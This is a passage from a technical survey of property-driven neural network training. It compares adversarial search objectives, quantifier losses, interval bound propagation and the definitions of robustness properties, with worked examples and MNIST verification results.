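Mądry and colleagues offer a partial justification. A local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it. By the theorem, a gradient step computed at that point lowers the loss in the smaller region, so training at least repairs the violation that the search found.

That argument gives no assurance about the rest of the region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that the update can be misleading if the search stops far below the maximum. In the linear example, if the search stops at $z = -0.1$, the loss there is $-0.1\theta - 0.4$. Training lowers it by increasing $\theta$, which raises the worst-case loss, $0.3\theta - 0.4$.

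A perfect search can mislead too, if several points tie for the maximum. In that case the theorem gives only the rate of change in a chosen direction $d$:

$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{z^*} \; d \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, z^*),$$

where the maximum runs over all the tied points. Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that moving against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. This is false. Suppose inputs A and B tie, the network has two parameters, and the gradients are $(1, 2)$ at A and $(1, -2)$ at B. A step of $(-0.1, -0.2)$, against the gradient at A, lowers the loss at A by 0.5 and raises the loss at B by 0.3. The worst-case loss rises by 0.3. A smaller step makes the rise smaller but never turns it into a fall. A step of $(-0.1, 0)$ would lower both losses by 0.1, but finding it takes the gradients at both points.

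The derivation does work for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses that version for an attacker who changes the network's parameters and the input together to lower the same loss. Lowering the loss at one minimizer is enough to lower the minimum, because the minimum can't be higher than the loss at any point. A maximum falls only if the loss falls at every point that attains it.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, when the right direction depends on all the maximizers. Exact ties are probably rare, but training is likely to produce near-ties because it keeps pushing down the highest point until another is about as high. With ordinary-sized steps, a near-tie causes the same problem.

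The gradient at one maximizer is still useful. Subgradients generalize the gradient to functions with kinks, and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* notes that here they are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers. The gradient at A and $(1, 0)$ are therefore both subgradients. On a convex problem, moving against any subgradient with shrinking steps leads to the optimum, even though single steps may increase the objective. Neural network training is not convex, so this result is an encouraging analogy but doesn't guarantee convergence.

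### Three objectives for the search

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the search maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. DL2's search violates this assumption by design, since it minimizes the loss of the negated property. Other systems maximize the property's own loss, either clipped at zero or signed.

Suppose the property is $g(z) \le 0$. The possible objectives are then:

- **Clipped:** maximize $\max(g(z), 0)$, the property's clipped loss.
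- **Negated:** minimize $\max(-g(z), 0)$, the clipped loss of "$g(z) > 0$". (DL2 adds a constant if $g(z)$ is exactly 0, which does not affect the gradient.)
- **Signed:** maximize $g(z)$ itself.

The signed score combines the other two, since $g = \max(g, 0) - \max(-g, 0)$. The clipped search has a gradient only where the property already fails and the negated search only where it still holds, while the signed search has a gradient in both cases.

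Take $g(z) = 3z - 0.4$ on $|z| \le 0.3$, and run PGD from $z = 0$ with a step of 0.1.

| Objective | Points visited | Final $g(z)$ | Property loss at the final point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 0 | −0.4 | 0 (no violation reported) |
| Negated | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Signed | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start, $g$ is −0.4, so the clipped loss is flat and the search never moves. It finds no violation, although every $z$ above about 0.133 violates the property. The negated search starts with a loss of 0.4, which falls to 0.1 at the next point and to zero at $z = 0.2$, where the search has found a counterexample and its gradient vanishes. The signed search continues to the edge of the region, where the violation is largest.

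The negated search does less harm in training than the table might suggest. Suppose training on $z = 0.2$ lowers the slope of $g$ from 3 to 1.9. Then $g(0.2)$ is −0.02, so the next negated search continues past 0.2 and finds a violation of 0.17 at $z = 0.3$. The search keeps finding violations until none remain, although each update trains on a violation smaller than the largest one. With the clipped search started at 0, the slope stays at 3 throughout training.

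Starting from a random point can help the clipped search find a violation. In this example, 28% of the interval violates the property, and a search that starts in that part climbs to the edge. Random starts help less with images, where random sampling finds far fewer violations than an attack does.

A compound postcondition makes the clipped search worse. The collision-avoidance rule requires at least one turn to score above clear of conflict, and DL2's loss for it is a product of four factors, one for each turn. Suppose clear of conflict scores 1 and the turns score 3, 4, 0.5 and 2. Three of the factors are zero, so the product and its gradient are zero. For the negated rule, that no turn scores above clear of conflict, DL2 adds the amounts by which the turns exceed it, 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 6. Every turn that scores above clear of conflict contributes to this gradient, so the search can make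 progress.

Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, a guide for a language in which engineers write specifications for networks, describes a signed loss in which a value below zero counts as true and a value above zero as false. This leaves a usable gradient on both sides of zero. The signed version needs a different rule for "or", because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Taking the smallest of the four differences works. In the example, the smallest is 1 − 4 = −3, and the search raises it by narrowing the gap between clear of conflict and the best turn.

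Letting search and training optimize different quantities is not necessarily a defect. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that adversarial training itself should work this way. They say that algorithms based on the usual zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, have not produced enough robustness. DL2's search and training already form a non-zero-sum game, but the drawback is that Danskin's theorem no longer links its updates to a worst-case loss.

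### Clipped and signed losses on MNIST

The 2026 experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, in which Marabou verified only about a quarter of the images for DL2, also covered signed losses. They were testing Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which has signed values, and included another signed logic adapted from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formalism for properties of signals over time. The requirement was strong classification robustness, meaning that the true class must score at least 0.7 throughout the ball, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Because this is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", the two signed logics give the same loss, and DL2's loss differs from it only by the clip.

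Flinkow and colleagues attacked each network twice with AutoPGD, once using the network's training loss and once using QLL's loss. The table shows the results alongside Marabou's, where "undecided" means that the verifier ran out of time. All figures are percentages, given as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Training | Pass, own loss | Pass, QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
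| No logical loss | – | 19.3 ± 18.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 14.2 ± 18.1 |
| DL2 (clipped) | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 62.7 ± 19.5 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 29.2 ± 19.8 |
| STL (signed) | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 ± 9.4 |
| QLL (signed) | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 ± 9.4 |

The three logics look equally good when each is tested by attacks that use its own loss, but the verifier's results differ sharply between them. For the signed logics, the verifier never found a counterexample and only sometimes ran out of time. Prediction accuracy was about 97.5% in every row, so the signed logics' better verification results did not come with more wrong labels.

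The two attack columns for DL2 are the most direct evidence about the search, because they come from the same trained networks and the same algorithm and differ only in the attack's loss. The attack found no violations with the clipped loss, but with the signed loss it found one for 37.3% of the images. The likely reason, as in the worked example, is that the clipped loss is flat for a digit whose true class scores above 0.7, so the attack cannot move and tests only its starting points. The DL2 networks also scored 100.0% under random sampling.

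DL2 training did help at half the radius, $\epsilon = 0.05$, where Marabou verified 95.6% of the images, against 66.6% for ordinary training. The DL2 networks mostly satisfied the property near each digit but not further out.

Besides DL2's vanishing gradients, Flinkow and colleagues suggest a second cause for the gap between DL2 and the signed logics: the range of a signed loss matches that of cross-entropy better. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show whether the signed loss helped in the search or in the parameter update, because the clip affects both. A clipped loss contributes nothing to the update once the property holds at the point found, whereas a signed loss keeps raising the true class's score. This effect was considerable here, because Flinkow and colleagues weighted the logical loss so that its gradient was half as large as the prediction loss's.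 The resulting wider margin above the threshold could explain much of the verified robustness even if the search were no better. Training with a clipped loss on points from a signed search would separate the effects of the search and the update.

The training objective in the paper also maximizes the property's own loss, which for DL2 amounts to the clipped search. DL2's original algorithm uses the negated search, which would have moved away from a digit that satisfies the property. The result is therefore evidence against DL2's loss within this training scheme, and may understate what DL2 achieves with its own search. The networks were also small, and Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

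### Other ways a search fails

A signed score does not help if its gradient points the wrong way. In the same paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks with $\epsilon = 0.2$ for classification robustness, which requires the true class to outscore every other class and so joins several comparisons with "and". The STL networks passed 68.5% of the time when attacked with their own loss and 8.2% when attacked with QLL's, and Marabou verified none of the tested images. STL's rule for "and" produces gradients that can point well away from the comparison closest to failing, so a search that follows them may improve a different comparison. Networks trained with Gödel logic, which takes the smallest truth value for "and", fell from 94.7% to 0.3%.

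Ordinary cross-entropy can also become flat. Once the true class's score exceeds every other score by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its predicted labels, but it can make a cross-entropy attack fail in this way. Maximizing the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the true class's score avoids the problem, because that difference never saturates.

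When a property limits how far the output moves, a search that starts at $x$ gets stuck there. The score for "the output moves by at most $\delta$" is $\lVert f(z) - f(x)\rVert - \delta$. At $z = x$ the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, and it gives no useful gradient because the distance has a kink there and its square is flat. Software typically returns zero or an undefined value for the gradient, so PGD stays at $x$ and finds no change in the output. Using the signed form doesn't help, because it depends on the same distance. For $f(z) = 3z$ and $x = 0$, a search from 0 never moves, while one from 0.01 soon reaches the edge of the interval $|z| \le 0.3$, where the output has moved by 0.9. A small random shift at the start is enough to avoid the problem. The Lipschitz property has the same problem, because both of its distances are zero at $x$.

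Restarts help against local maxima, but the number needed depends on how often a random start leads to a violation. Flinkow and colleagues used two restarts for MNIST in the QLL experiments, and 30 and 80 in the earlier framework paper. If 5% of random starts lead to a violation, two restarts miss it 90% of the time, 30 restarts 21% of the time and 80 restarts 2% of the time. If only one start in 10,000 succeeds, even 80 restarts miss it more than 99% of the time.

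If a search misses a violation during training, that update doesn't correct it, but the next search over the same region may still find it. In an evaluation, a miss counts as a pass, so the final search needs a larger budget than the training searches and an attack loss that has a nonzero gradient even where the property holds.

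## Ways of approximating "for all inputs" in a loss

Training can approximate "for all inputs" in several ways, one of which is to search the region and use the loss at the worst point found. Let $g(z)$ be the property's signed loss at input $z$. The property holds throughout the region $R$ exactly when the maximum loss, $M = \max_{z \in R} g(z)$, is at most 0. Computing $M$ exactly at every training step takes far too long for most networks, so training uses an approximation that is faster to compute.

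The table compares the options on an example with $n = 1{,}000$ random inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from a region, where $g_i$ stands for $g(z_i)$. The property holds with a margin of 1 at 999 of them ($g_i = -1$) and fails by 5 at the last one ($g_i = 5$). That input is also the worst point in the region, so $M = 5$.

| Stand-in | Formula | Position relative to $M$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
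| Average over samples | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$ | At or below | −0.994 |
| Power mean of the violations | $\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(g_i,0)^p\big)^{1/p}$ | At or below, if $M \ge 0$ | 0.158 for $p=2$ |
| Soft maximum over samples | $\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_i e^{p g_i}$ | Either side | 6.25 for $p=1$ |
| Worst point found by a search | $g(z^*)$ | At or below | 5, or −1 if the search gets stuck |
| Computed upper bound | some $U \ge M$ | At or above | 5 or more |

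A lower bound on $M$, such as the value found by a search, can only disprove the property, while an upper bound can only prove it.

### Averages and soft maxima over samples

In the example, the average is almost the same as for a network with no violations, which would get −1. Clipping each $g_i$ at zero stops satisfied points from offsetting violations and gives 0.005. A clipped average is zero only if no sample violates the property, but a positive value can come from many small violations or a few large ones. A network that fails by 0.01 everywhere gets 0.01, so the average ranks it as worse than the network that fails by 5 at one point in a thousand. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of DL2, that only a loss of exactly zero has a fixed logical meaning and training never reaches it in practice.

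Training on the signed average also uses 99.9% of the gradient to widen margins that are already wide enough, because each of the 1,000 samples contributes equally.

A power mean gives more weight to large violations. Logic Tensor Networks, a framework by Badreddine and colleagues, assigns every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and usually scores "for all" as

$$1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-a_i)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

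where $a_i$ is the truth value at sample $i$. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the smallest truth value. If 999 samples are fully true and one is fully false, the result is 0.999 for $p=1$, 0.968 for $p=2$ and 0.499 for $p=10$. A large $p$ is therefore needed before one counterexample matters much, but a large $p$ also concentrates the gradient on a few samples.

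The soft maximum, or log-sum-exp, lies between the largest sample value and that value plus $\log(n)/p$. In the example with $p=1$, the one violation receives 29% of the gradient instead of 0.1%. However, the excess over the largest value grows with the number of samples. If all 1,000 samples had a value of −1, the soft maximum with $p=1$ would be 5.9, which would suggest a serious violation where there is none. Avoiding this error requires $p$ to be about 7 or more.

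All of these formulas depend on the sampled points, so none of them can detect a violation outside the sample. If violations fill 0.1% of the region, 1,000 random draws miss all of them 37% of the time.

### Giving the quantifier a meaning inside the logic

DL2 handles "for all" outside its logic, with a search. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a language whose formulas can contain "for all" and "there exists" and nest them freely. The language works with any of several differentiable logics. In this language, higher values mean "truer", the reverse of the convention used here, so the worst input is the one with the lowest value.

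When "for all" ranges over finitely many things, such as the ten classes of a digit classifier, it is defined by writing out the statement for each one and joining the statements with "and". When it ranges over infinitely many inputs, each variable has a probability distribution $p$, and "for all" is defined as the "minimised expected value".

$$\mathbb{E}_{\min}[h(X)] = \lim_{\gamma \to 0} \int_{\lVert x - x_{\min}\rVert \le \gamma} p(x)\,h(x)\,dx,$$

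where $h(x)$ is the truth value of the formula at $x$ and $x_{\min}$ is the point where $h$ is lowest. "There exists" uses the highest point in the same way.

The printed formula is missing a division of the integral by the probability of the small ball, so for a bounded density and a bounded $h$ the integral shrinks to 0 regardless of the property. Every "for all" would then be true in this language's version of DL2, where 0 means "true", and false in Gödel logic, where 0 means "false". Dividing by the ball's probability fixes this, and for a continuous $h$ the result is $h(x_{\min})$, the true worst case.

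Ślusarz and colleagues present DL2's search as a special case of this definition, since the worst perturbation is the minimum within the ball. DL2 searches for this minimum with PGD, which may return another point. Ślusarz and colleagues also reject the finite sequences of values that Logic Tensor Networks uses for its variables, because a loss is meant to approximate an unknown distribution, not only a sample from it.

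"For every $z$, A and B" means the same as "for every $z$, A, and for every $z$, B", but the two can have different losses when the loss for "for all" is the worst case over $z$. Suppose that on $0 \le z \le 1$, A is violated by $z$ and B by $1 - z$. DL2 adds the violations for "and", so the first statement has a loss of 1, because the violations sum to 1 at every $z$, and the second has a loss of 2, because A and B each have a worst violation of 1. If "and" takes the larger violation instead, both losses are 1. Among the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues examine, only Gödel logic, which uses minimum and maximum, has a worst-case quantifier that agrees with its "and" in this way.

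Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the signed logic of the 2026 MNIST experiment, uses a soft maximum for "and":

$$a \wedge b \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{p}\log\big(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\big).$$

Joining a statement to itself with this "and" raises its loss by $\log(2)/p$, and joining $n$ copies raises it by $\log(n)/p$. The rule therefore can't extend directly to infinitely many inputs, because the excess would grow without limit. Replacing the sum by an average over the region removes it:

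$$\tfrac{1}{p}\log\Big(\text{average over } R \text{ of } e^{p\,g(z)}\Big).$$

Capucci's 2024 paper *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* proposes quantifiers of this kind, based on means. It uses truth values that multiply instead of losses that add, and in that setting the formula above becomes a type of harmonic mean. This quantifier agrees exactly with QLL's "and", because the average of sums equals the sum of averages.

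The quantifier never exceeds the true worst case, but it can fall far below it. If violations of size $v$ fill a fraction $q$ of the region, and the rest contributes little, its value is about $v - \log(1/q)/p$. In the example above, $q$ is 0.001 and $v$ is 5, so with $p=5$ the value is about 3.6. For images, $q$ can be tiny. If a digit with 784 pixels is misclassified only when every pixel moves in its harmful direction, the violations fill a fraction $2^{-784}$ of the cube. Then $\log(1/q)$ is about 543, and $p$ would have to exceed about 109 for a violation of 5 to give a positive value.

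Neither of the 2026 papers on QLL puts a quantifier over inputs into the logic. Capucci and colleagues prove that, for specifications without quantifiers, a loss $L$ corresponds to a degree of satisfaction $e^{-L}$, so every value of the loss has a logical meaning, not only zero. Flinkow and colleagues write the worst case over the ε-ball outside the formula and approximate it by search. They say their biggest limitation is the missing link between the loss value and satisfaction of the property, and refer to Capucci's 2024 paper for the first-order extension they think is needed to establish it.

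QLL's training loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact worst-case loss. Its soft maximum over the ten classes, with $p=5$, exceeds the largest of the ten comparisons by up to 0.46, but its search over inputs may fall short of the maximum by any amount.

### Interval bound propagation

An upper bound replaces the search with a calculation that covers every input in the region at once. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced for training. It pushes the whole input box through the network and keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the calculation:

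1. Describe the input box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, with one entry per coordinate. For an ε-ball in the maximum norm, $\mu$ is the image and every entry of $r$ is $\epsilon$.
2. For a layer that computes $Wz + b$, the new centre is $W\mu + b$ and the new radius is $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The limits are the centre minus and plus the radius.
3. For an increasing activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, apply the function to both limits.
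4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output.

Computing the bound takes one pass for the centres and one for the radii, roughly as much computation as running the network twice. A search with 20 steps and two restarts takes 40 forward and 40 backward passes.

IBP's bounds at each layer are correct, but they can be loose because IBP does not track how units depend on one another. For example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always 0, can be written as a network with two hidden units that both receive $x$. For $x$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$, each unit's input has centre 0 and radius 0.1. ReLU turns this interval into $[0, 0.1]$, with centre 0.05 and radius 0.05. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, so its centre is $0.05 - 0.05 = 0$. Its radius is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$, because the radii add up regardless of the signs of the weights. IBP therefore gives the output interval $[-0.1,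 0.1]$. An output of 0.1 would require the first unit to be 0.1 and the second to be 0, which is impossible because the two units always have the same value.

Tighter methods keep some of that dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in $x$. On this interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.05$. The difference of the two units is then at most $0.5x + 0.05 - 0.5x = 0.05$, half the IBP bound. Splitting the interval at 0 makes the bound exact, because both units equal $x$ on one side and 0 on the other. Complete verifiers, which can decide every case given enough time, repeat this bounding and splitting.

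How loose the bound is also depends on the weights. A network with all its weights set to zero computes the same function as $f$, and IBP's bound for it is exactly 0. Training on the bound can therefore lower the loss by improving the network's behavior or by moving it to weights that give a tighter bound. Tighter bounds help if the aim is a proof, but favoring them restricts which networks training can reach.

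For classification, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the bound becomes a loss. IBP supplies a lower limit $\underline{m}_i$ on the true class's lead over each other class $i$, and cross-entropy is then evaluated at these limits:

$$\max_{x \in R} \mathcal{L}(x) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big).$$

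Suppose there are three classes and the true class's score exceeds the other two by at least 3 and 1 throughout the ball, so the label is safe. At those leads the loss would be 0.35. If IBP can guarantee leads of only 2 and −1, the verified loss is 1.35, and training penalizes the network as if the label could change.

Bounds are loosest early in training and for large regions. Gowal and colleagues started from a tiny ball and increased $\epsilon$ over hundreds of epochs, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one. CROWN-IBP (2020) uses IBP for the hidden layers and the tighter linear relaxation for the output, then shifts to pure IBP as the ball grows. Later work shortened the schedule with a special initialization and regularization. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, agrees that linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds than IBP.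 But the best training results currently come from methods built on IBP, which Kaulen and colleagues call perhaps surprising.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

Networks trained on the full bound classify ordinary images much worse than conventionally trained ones. Two newer methods therefore combine the bound with a search.

The first, SABR (2023), runs PGD to find a point with high loss and then applies IBP to a small box around it, inside the region. A setting $\tau$ gives the size of the small box as a fraction of the full one. At $\tau = 1$ the method is plain IBP, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In the example above, the full interval gave output limits of ±0.1. A box reaching 0.01 to either side of $x = 0.05$ gives each unit the interval $[0.04, 0.06]$, so the output limits are ±0.02. The resulting loss is an upper bound for the small box but not for the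 full region, because a violation outside the box can exceed it.

MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the two losses directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the point that PGD found. The search loss is at or below the true worst case and the verified loss is at or above it, so some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives exactly the right value. Nobody knows that $\alpha$, and it differs between images. If the search loss is 0.5, the verified loss 3 and the true worst case 0.6, the right $\alpha$ is 0.04, while $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 0.75. De Palma and colleagues, who proposed the method, sometimes let PGD search a larger ball than the one they want to certify. In that case the search loss can exceed the true worst case too.

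Neither loss is a guarantee by itself, so researchers certify the trained network separately. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a complete verifier proves that the network's label is correct throughout the ball.

Comparing these methods is difficult because each has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report one hand-tuned combination. *CTBENCH* (2024) retuned the main algorithms under the same conditions. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the advantage of the newer ones over the older ones shrank considerably. *CTBENCH* also found that certified models have a less fragmented loss surface, which probably makes gradient search on them more reliable.

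Kaulen and colleagues argue that CTBENCH still tuned each method to a single compromise between certified and ordinary accuracy, often at the expense of ordinary accuracy. They tuned the learning rate, the schedule, the size of the training ball, the PGD settings and each method's own trade-off settings together, and looked for every combination that no other beat on both measures. To save time, they used a fast, incomplete verifier in place of the complete one during tuning.

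Most methods again improved on their published results. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified guarantees, so neither is better overall. Progress in recent years was much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for larger balls. A ranking based on single results can therefore mostly reflect how each team chose to balance ordinary accuracy against certified guarantees.

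That comparison covers only classification robustness in the maximum norm, but IBP accepts any box, including the collision-avoidance box, which has a different range for each measurement. The bound also extends to the loss for a logical formula, provided that this loss never falls when one of its parts rises, as is true of sums, maxima, minima and products of non-negative numbers.

To prove that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, IBP can compute an upper bound on how much its score exceeds that of each of the four turns. If the bounds are 2, 0.5, −0.3 and 1, the third turn outscores clear of conflict everywhere in the box, which proves the property. The property also holds if one turn outscores clear of conflict only in one half of the box and another turn does so only in the other half. But then no single turn has a negative bound, so IBP cannot prove the property without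 splitting the box.

For an output-distance property, which limits how far the output may move, the output intervals give the bound directly. They work poorly for a Lipschitz property, which limits the output's movement relative to the input's. Interval methods bound the two movements separately, and over a box that contains the original image the smallest input movement is zero, so satisfying the bound would require the output not to move at all. Certified Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by restricting the weights.

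### How far the stand-ins differ in practice

Random sampling is the most lenient test. Casadio and colleagues found that random draws satisfied an output-distance property 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time. They considered these figures deceptively high and excluded random sampling from the rest of their analysis. For an ordinarily trained network, a verifier confirmed the output-distance property on only 0.5% of the Fashion-MNIST test images.

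Sampling also worked poorly for training. Casadio and colleagues added two altered copies of each image, drawn from its ε-ball, to the training data. Small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units then resisted attacks less well than networks trained without the added images. An 18-layer network benefited from the extra images but did worse than networks trained with a search.

In their 2026 MNIST experiment on classification robustness with $\epsilon = 0.2$, Flinkow and colleagues compared random sampling, two attacks and a verifier on the same networks. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. These are percentages of single draws in the random column and of test images in the other columns. "Undecided" again means Marabou ran out of time.

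| Training | Random draws pass | Pass, attack on own loss | Pass, attack on QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logical loss | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The paper's main results table reports the attack on each network's own loss, which the appendix calls the "self oracle". Gödel logic scores best on this measure, with 94.7% against 67.7% for QLL, but the order reverses under the verifier. On the Gödel networks, the verifier proved the property for none of the tested images and left only 0.4% undecided, so it found a violating input for more than 99% of them.

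The 94.7% mostly reflects a weak attack, because with Gödel logic, as with DL2's clipped loss, the gradient vanishes once the constraint holds. The attack found violations for about 5% of the images, roughly the rate at which single random draws violated the constraint. The attack on the QLL loss does not have this problem, and its result was within 0.3 points of the verifier's.

For the QLL networks, both attacks used the same kind of loss and so agree. The gap between 67.7% and 46.0% is harder to interpret because Marabou timed out on 30.0% of the images and found a violation for the other 24.0%. If every undecided case were safe, the verified share would rise to 76.0%. This can exceed the attacks' 67.7% because Marabou checked only a random subset of the test images. The true share is therefore probably between 46% and 68%, and an unknown part of the gap comes from the time limit rather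 than from violations the attacks missed. The verified share also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. QLL training reduced ordinary accuracy modestly, from 97.6% without a logical loss to 96.1%.

At half the radius, $\epsilon = 0.1$, Marabou verified 88.2% of the images for the QLL networks and left 0.8% undecided, but it still verified none for the Gödel networks.

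Random sampling did not distinguish these two kinds of network, which scored 95.3% (Gödel) and 95.9% (QLL). On Fashion-MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues tested a different rule: an item of clothing must score higher as its own class than as any type of footwear, and vice versa. Random samples satisfied this rule at least 99.8% of the time for every network they trained, while the verified share ranged from 19.0% to 97.4%.

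## Classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness as training targets

Researchers have formalized the requirement "a small change to the input should not matter" as at least four properties. All four use an ε-ball around a data point as the input region and differ only in the postcondition. The choice of postcondition determines the loss, the information required for training and how likely a verifier is to confirm the result.

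### Four properties and their losses

Let $\hat{x}$ be a data point with true label $y$, and let $f_i(x)$ be the network's output for class $i$. Each condition in the table must hold for every $x$ with $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert \le \epsilon$. The losses use DL2's clipped comparison but omit the constant DL2 adds for exact ties.

| Property | Condition on the output | Clipped loss at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
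| Classification robustness | $f_i(x) < f_y(x)$ for every $i \ne y$ | $\sum_{i \ne y} \max(f_i(x) - f_y(x),\, 0)$ |
| Strong classification robustness | $f_y(x) \ge \eta$ | $\max(\eta - f_y(x),\, 0)$ |
| Output-distance robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert \le \delta$ | $\max(\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert - \delta,\, 0)$ |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert \le L\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert$ | $\max(\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert - L\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert,\, 0)$ |

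Suppose a network outputs probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at $\hat{x}$, the true class is the first, and the thresholds are $\eta = 0.52$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $L = 2$. At a point 0.1 away, the output is (0.45, 0.5, 0.05). The classification loss is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, because the second class is now more probable than the true one. The strong classification loss is 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.07. The largest change in any output is 0.3, so the output-distance loss is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The Lipschitz loss subtracts $L$ times the input distance instead of $\delta$, which gives 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1.

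Suppose the output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at a point 0.02 from $\hat{x}$. The true class still has the highest probability, which is above 0.52, and no output has changed by more than 0.1, so three of the losses are zero. The Lipschitz loss is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06, because Lipschitz robustness allows the output to change less the closer the input is to $\hat{x}$.

Classification robustness can be expressed as a loss, although Casadio and colleagues, who set out these four definitions, state that DL2 cannot do this because the definition contains arg max, which picks the highest-scoring class and is not differentiable. They therefore used data augmentation as a substitute when training for this property. The condition can be written without arg max, because class $y$ has the highest score when every other class scores lower. With ten classes, that is an "and" of nine comparisons, each of which has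 a loss. Fischer and colleagues had already defined the condition this way in DL2's query language in 2019, and the 2026 MNIST experiments with signed logics trained on it directly.

Casadio and colleagues also object to measuring stability against the network's own label instead of the true one, because finding that label takes an arg max too. But training can compute the label once at $\hat{x}$ and treat it as a constant, so no gradient has to pass through the arg max.

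A Lipschitz loss also doesn't need a fixed $L$. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, search each ball for a bad input $x$ and compute the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert}{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert}.$$

They add the highest ratio to the ordinary training loss. This removes the need to choose $L$, but the ratio reaches zero only if the output does not change at all. Training therefore keeps flattening the network until the ordinary loss would rise by more than the ratio falls, so the result depends on the relative size of the two terms.

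### Which properties imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant $L$ implies output-distance robustness with $\delta = \epsilon L$. For any $x$ in the ball,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(\hat{x})\rVert \;\le\; L\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert \;\le\; L\epsilon.$$

Output-distance robustness with $\delta = \epsilon L$ does not imply Lipschitz robustness with constant $L$. Let $\hat{x} = 0$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, so that $\delta = 1$, and take a network with one input that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(100z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(100z - 1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $z = 0$ and $z = 0.01$ and then stays at 1. It never changes by more than 1, so the network satisfies output-distance robustness. At $z = 0.01$, however, the output has changed by 100 times the input distance, so the network fails Lipschitz robustness.

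Casadio and colleagues go further and say that some models with output-distance robustness do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any $L$. They argue that one can always make the input distance small enough to break the inequality. This would work if the change in output stayed large as the input distance shrank, as it does for a function that jumps. It also works for $\sqrt{|z|}$ at zero, which is continuous but becomes infinitely steep.

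A ReLU network does neither. In the maximum norm, a layer with weights $W$ can enlarge the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute weights leading into one unit. ReLU never enlarges a distance. Multiplying the factors of all layers therefore gives an $L$ that works everywhere:

$$L = \lVert W_1\rVert_\infty \cdot \lVert W_2\rVert_\infty \cdots \lVert W_k\rVert_\infty.$$

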